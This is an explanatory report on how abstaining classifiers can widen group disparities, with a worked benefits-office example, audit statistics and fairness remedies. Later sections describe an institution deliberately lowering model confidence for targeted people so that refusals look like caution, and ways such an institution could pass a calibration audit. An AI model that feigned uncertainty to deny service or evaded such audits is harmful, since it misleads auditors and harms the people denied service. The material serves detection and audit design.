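Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this effect systematically, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They chose five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, the model decides whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so the model learns to associate blond hair with women and does badly on blond men.

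On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more often, but accuracy for the worst-served group did not always rise. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Jones and colleagues raised the threshold until the model answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. On the other three datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

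The explanation depends on what Jones and colleagues call the margin. They rescale confidence to start at 0 for a pure guess. The margin m is the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ, which leaves

accuracy = P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with an average and standard deviation of 1. With no threshold, the model is right 84 percent of the time. With a threshold of 1, it answers 52 percent of cases and is right on 96 percent of them. In a second group, the average margin is −0.25 because the model is often confidently wrong. The same threshold lowers coverage to 33 percent and accuracy from 40 to 32 percent. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if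 it starts above 50 percent and falls if it starts below.

Even when a threshold helps every group, it may help the worst-performing group least. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a group-agnostic reference, a hypothetical system that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributes them across groups without regard to membership. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst-performing group.

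As a remedy, researchers trained the model to do as well as possible on the group where it was least accurate. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and raising the threshold then helped the worst group too. But to train a model this way, developers need to know which group each training example belongs to.

Later work has found the effect in some settings but not in others. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify photographs by matching them with text descriptions. They compared two confidence scores, the gap between the two highest logits and the highest logit alone. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds shown against land or water, using the gap left the least-answered group's coverage 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage when the target was 80 percent. Using the highest logit left it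 only 4 to 6 points below, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

On NICO++, which contains images of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, the second score narrowed the coverage gap for only two of the three models, by 3 to 4 points. It raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points for all three. The first score often produced more errors in the worst Waterbirds group than the group-agnostic reference would have, but there was no clear excess on NICO++. A score that treats groups evenly on one dataset may therefore not do so on a team's own cases.

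### Two groups with equal accuracy

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 questions in the office's audited month came from claimants writing in a second language. Suppose also that the assistant, if it had answered every question, would have been right as often on these as on the rest.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Right if it had answered everything | 89.5% | 89.5% |
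| Coverage | 80% | 55% |
| Selective risk | 4% | 4% |
| Withheld answers that were right | 1,016 of 1,600 (64%) | 734 of 900 (82%) |
| Right among those scoring 0.60 up to 0.70 | 330 of 440 (75%) | 223 of 260 (86%) |

Second-language claimants have to wait for a caseworker more than twice as often as first-language claimants, although the assistant answers their questions just as well. Their confidence scores understate the accuracy of their answers, perhaps because unusual spelling lowers the scores without making the answers worse. When the score is between 0.60 and 0.70, accuracy is below the break-even point of 80 percent for first-language claimants but not for second-language claimants, so withholding answers is justified only for the first group. The audit's combined accuracy for this band, 79 percent, hid the difference.

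To reveal this, the office's log also needs to record the claimant's group. The assistant should not see that field, so the office can store it separately and link it by case number. Reviewers then need only the status field to calculate coverage by group. To compare errors and withheld answers, they also need the scores, the answers and the marks. They should also compare groups within the same topic, because second-language claimants may ask more questions about residence rules, which are harder. The delay after each hand-off shows whether both groups wait equally long.

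Checking only the released answers would have missed the problem, since selective risk is 4 percent in both groups. The group-agnostic reference would also have a selective risk of 4 percent in each group, but its coverage would be 75 percent in both, so the office has to compare coverage as well. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly warns that, in decisions such as lending, a disparity measured only among accepted people leaves out any disparity among those rejected, and that a decision-maker can learn to hide the true disparity this way.

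### What small groups can show

Coverage is easy to measure because the log records whether the system answered each question. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error for the second-language group is about 2 percentage points. Accuracy is harder to measure because experts have to mark the answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 86 percent accuracy in the confidence band from 0.60 to 0.70, they would have to mark about 210 answers from each group. The second-language group has only 260 answers in that band in a month.

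Small groups can make an audit misleading. One common rule of thumb is to flag a group if its rate is less than four-fifths of another group's. Suppose the assistant's true coverage is 75 percent for everyone, and the office checks 30 groups of 20 questions each against the overall figure, which puts the limit at 60 percent. Each group has a 4 percent chance of falling below the limit by luck, so the office has about a 71 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Using the same rule, the office would miss a real difference between 75 and 61 percent in two groups with thousands of questions each.

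In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes replacing fixed limits on disparity with tests that depend on group size. For large groups, the method compares the disparity with its expected sampling error. For small groups, it uses Bayesian inference to give a range of plausible disparities. It also calculates the smallest disparity it could detect in a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in what Ferrara calls the "no-power zone", where failing to find a disparity is not evidence of equal treatment.

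Sahoo and colleagues do not report an error rate for the worst group if any group has fewer than 25 answers. Even 25 is very few, because a group with no errors among them could still have a true error rate of up to 13 percent, by the Wilson interval. The office can combine several months of answers for a small group if the model and the rules have not changed.

### Abstaining when a prediction looks unfair

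Most remedies change the training or the threshold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system, IFAC, that can abstain when a prediction may be discriminatory. IFAC checks each prediction in three steps.

1. It looks for a suspicious pattern in the model's predictions. In the paper's example, the model predicted a low income for 90 percent of women aged 60 to 69 working in sales, but for only 40 percent of men of the same age and occupation.
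2. If the person fits such a pattern, IFAC finds the most similar people in the training data, both inside and outside a favored reference group, here white men. It treats the prediction as unfair if the shares with a good outcome differ by more than a set amount, which was 30 percentage points in the main tests.
3. It then considers confidence. IFAC keeps fair, confident predictions and abstains on fair, uncertain ones. It also abstains on unfair predictions that are confident. If a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, IFAC reverses it.

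When IFAC abstains for unfairness, a human reviewer sees the pattern and the comparison. If the similar white men all worked longer hours, the reviewer may decide that the original prediction was reasonable.

Lenders and colleagues tested the method on US income data and Wisconsin criminal records. The table gives results for a random forest classifier on the income data. Both abstaining systems had a target coverage of 80 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of high-income people whom the system predicted to have low incomes.

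| Method | Accuracy | False negatives, white men | False negatives, Black women | Widest gap between any two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 78% | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| Confidence alone | 83% | 26% | 67% | 40 points |
| IFAC | 80% | 37% | 49% | 20 points |

Abstaining on confidence alone helped white men and hurt Black women, as Jones and colleagues' results suggest it would. IFAC narrowed the gap, but partly by making more mistakes about white men than the system without abstention did. It also raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, compared with 5 for abstaining on confidence alone. The figures for small groups are imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 points for Black women.

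The improvement was smaller on the criminal records, and one of the three types of classifier showed none. A looser test of unfairness, which treated everyone who fit a suspicious pattern as possibly affected, worked better on these records with a random forest. Lenders and colleagues have not tested whether the explanations help reviewers make fairer decisions. The reversal rule would also be hard to defend at the benefits office. If the assistant's confidence is too low to classify a claimant as entitled, that is not a good reason to classify the claimant as not entitled, and a caseworker should decide.

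*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) avoids using confidence to decide when to abstain because of the effect on small subgroups. Its method abstains only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup. A small subgroup would therefore not be denied predictions merely because the model had seen few similar people.

### Whether coverage or error rates should be equal

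Jones and colleagues left open how to weigh unequal coverage, and researchers still disagree about what a fair system should equalize. Equal coverage would give every group the same chance of an immediate answer. Sahoo and colleagues prove that a single threshold gives all groups equal coverage, whatever the threshold's value, if and only if the confidence score is independent of group membership. An office could also get equal coverage by setting a different threshold for each group.

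A system can achieve equal coverage by becoming worse at choosing what to answer. Sahoo and colleagues demonstrate this by mixing random numbers into a score. Adding more randomness shrinks the coverage gap but makes the score worse at predicting which answers are right. They therefore compare any apparently fairer score with these randomized versions. For one model on NICO++, a randomized score did at least as well as the highest logit on both the coverage gap and the overall error rate, and better on one of them.

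Equal error rates have the opposite weakness, because a system can keep errors low in a group by refusing to answer most of that group's questions. The benefits assistant already has equal selective risk in both language groups, but second-language claimants still wait far more often.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues against withholding uncertain predictions at all when a human makes the final decision. It examines two hypothetical systems under UK law, one for consumer credit and one for the risk of reoffending. A confidence threshold that doesn't refer to race or sex can still send more people from one group to a loan officer who has no prediction. Those applicants may wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. The paper argues that this disadvantage could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010.

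They prefer to show the human every prediction, with a yellow flag on uncertain ones. They consider this easier to justify legally, though it also carries a risk of discrimination, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether it improves decisions. The experiment with wildlife photographs gives reason to doubt that it does, since seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy on deferred cases. The argument also applies less directly to the benefits assistant, which sends its answers straight to claimants.

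A better rule for the benefits office would be to release an answer whenever its probability of being right exceeds the break-even accuracy, whichever group the claimant belongs to, and to let abstention rates differ between groups. This requires scores that are calibrated within each group. In the example, the rule would remove much of the coverage gap, because many of the answers withheld from second-language claimants are good enough to release. If the assistant really were less accurate for some group, equal coverage would only give that group more wrong answers.

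The costs may also differ. If the cost of a hand-off is 3 instead of 2 for second-language claimants, because they find it harder to deal with a caseworker by phone, their break-even accuracy falls to 70 percent. The office needs legal advice before it uses language to adjust scores or thresholds. A confidence score unaffected by unusual spelling would avoid that difficulty.

### When an institution only claims to be uncertain

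The unequal abstentions described so far were unintended. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest institution can also deliberately make its model report low confidence for people it wants to turn away, so that refusing them service looks like caution. The paper proposes a safeguard that combines a calibration check with a cryptographic proof.

The check needs a reference dataset of cases with known correct answers. The auditor sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, as in calculating ECE. The model passes if

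|accuracy − average confidence| ≤ α

in every bin, where α is a tolerance that the auditor chooses in advance. Artificially low confidence creates a bin in which the answers are right far more often than their scores imply. A test of accuracy alone would miss this, because the answers themselves remain as good as before.

An institution could defeat the check by reporting false scores or showing the auditor a different model. Letting the auditor run the real model could prevent this, but a company may refuse to protect its intellectual property. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a hidden object has some property without revealing anything else about it.

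First, the institution makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model from the auditor and prevents the institution from changing it. For each reference case, the institution then proves that the answer and the confidence came from the committed model and that it put the case in the right bin. It also proves that it added up the totals correctly. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within the tolerance. Under the method's cryptographic assumptions, an institution that breaks the protocol cannot make a failing model pass.

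The auditor also has to ensure that the institution uses the committed model for its customers, for example by requiring the same kind of proof for a random sample of real decisions. The institution should commit to the model before it sees the reference cases, so it cannot prepare for them.

### Results and costs of the safeguard

Rabanser and colleagues used five datasets to compare models before and after tampering. The two image datasets are CIFAR-100, whose photographs the model sorted into 20 broad categories, and UTKFace, for which it estimated people's ages. The table shows the calibration gap for the bin that the tampering targeted.

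| Dataset | Share of cases targeted | ECE before | ECE after | Calibration gap in the targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.033 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 seconds |
| UTKFace | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
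| Income | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |

Tampering raised ECE, the average calibration error, on every dataset, but an average can hide a problem that affects few people. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, because even models that haven't been tampered with are imperfectly calibrated. At a tolerance of 0.03, an auditor who looked only at ECE would pass both the tampered loan model and the tampered income model. The calibration gaps in the targeted bins, 0.11 and 0.09, are much easier to notice.

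The CIFAR-100 result probably makes detection look easier than it is. If tampering had changed the scores of only 1 percent of cases, ECE could have risen by at most about 0.02, but it reportedly rose by 0.12. The scores of many other cases must also have changed, unless the researchers calculated ECE differently for this dataset. An institution whose tampering changed fewer other scores would be harder to catch through ECE.

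The proof takes little computation for small models. The 9,000 reference cases in the loan test would take about an hour at the reported speed. The 4,741 face images would take 18 days and about 6 terabytes of communication, at 1.27 gigabytes per image. Rabanser and colleagues measured or estimated these figures on a single laptop, so splitting the work among several machines would reduce the time. The benefits assistant's language model would be far larger than the network used for the faces, and Rabanser and colleagues did not test any language model.

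A public office may not need the cryptography if it can let an independent auditor run the assistant under a confidentiality agreement, because the auditor can then check the calibration directly.

### Dependence on the reference data

The proof guarantees that the institution calculated the result correctly, but the result covers only the people represented in the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from that data, the tampering became much harder to detect. The model still looked slightly underconfident when none were left, probably because the tampering had also affected similar cases.

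A random sample may contain too few people from the group of concern. If the group makes up 1 percent of claimants, an auditor needs about 10,000 random cases to get 100 of its members. The auditor can work more efficiently by selecting extra cases from groups that might have been targeted. Running the check separately for each group keeps other people's results from hiding the problem. Suppose one bin contains 1,000 ordinary cases with 55 percent confidence and 55 percent accuracy, and 50 targeted cases with the same confidence but 95 percent accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 40 percentage points for the targeted group, but only about 2 for the whole bin.

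Auditors who collect their own data can keep the institution from choosing easy cases, but they have to find people's records and establish the correct answers. Data from the institution are cheaper and can stay private, but the auditor has to trust that they are representative. That trust may be acceptable when a hospital checks its own system, but it is a poor basis for investigating a lender suspected of discrimination.

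To choose α, Rabanser and colleagues recommend first measuring ordinary calibration error on several representative datasets, then allowing for chance and for the stakes of the decision. Chance matters most in small bins. In a bin of 50 cases with a true accuracy of 80 percent, measured accuracy will typically be off by about 6 percentage points even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so a strict tolerance would fail many models that no one had deliberately miscalibrated.

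A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that anyone tampered with the model. The benefits assistant would fail because the answers it scored between 0.60 and 0.70 were right 79 percent of the time, yet nobody lowered its scores on purpose. Investigators would need to examine how the developers trained and changed the model, and whether the low scores served the institution's interests.

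A dishonest institution could pass the check while denying service in other ways. It could set an unreasonably high threshold for a well-calibrated score, or send people to a review process so slow that they give up. So auditors also need the threshold applied to each case and a record of what happened after each hand-off.
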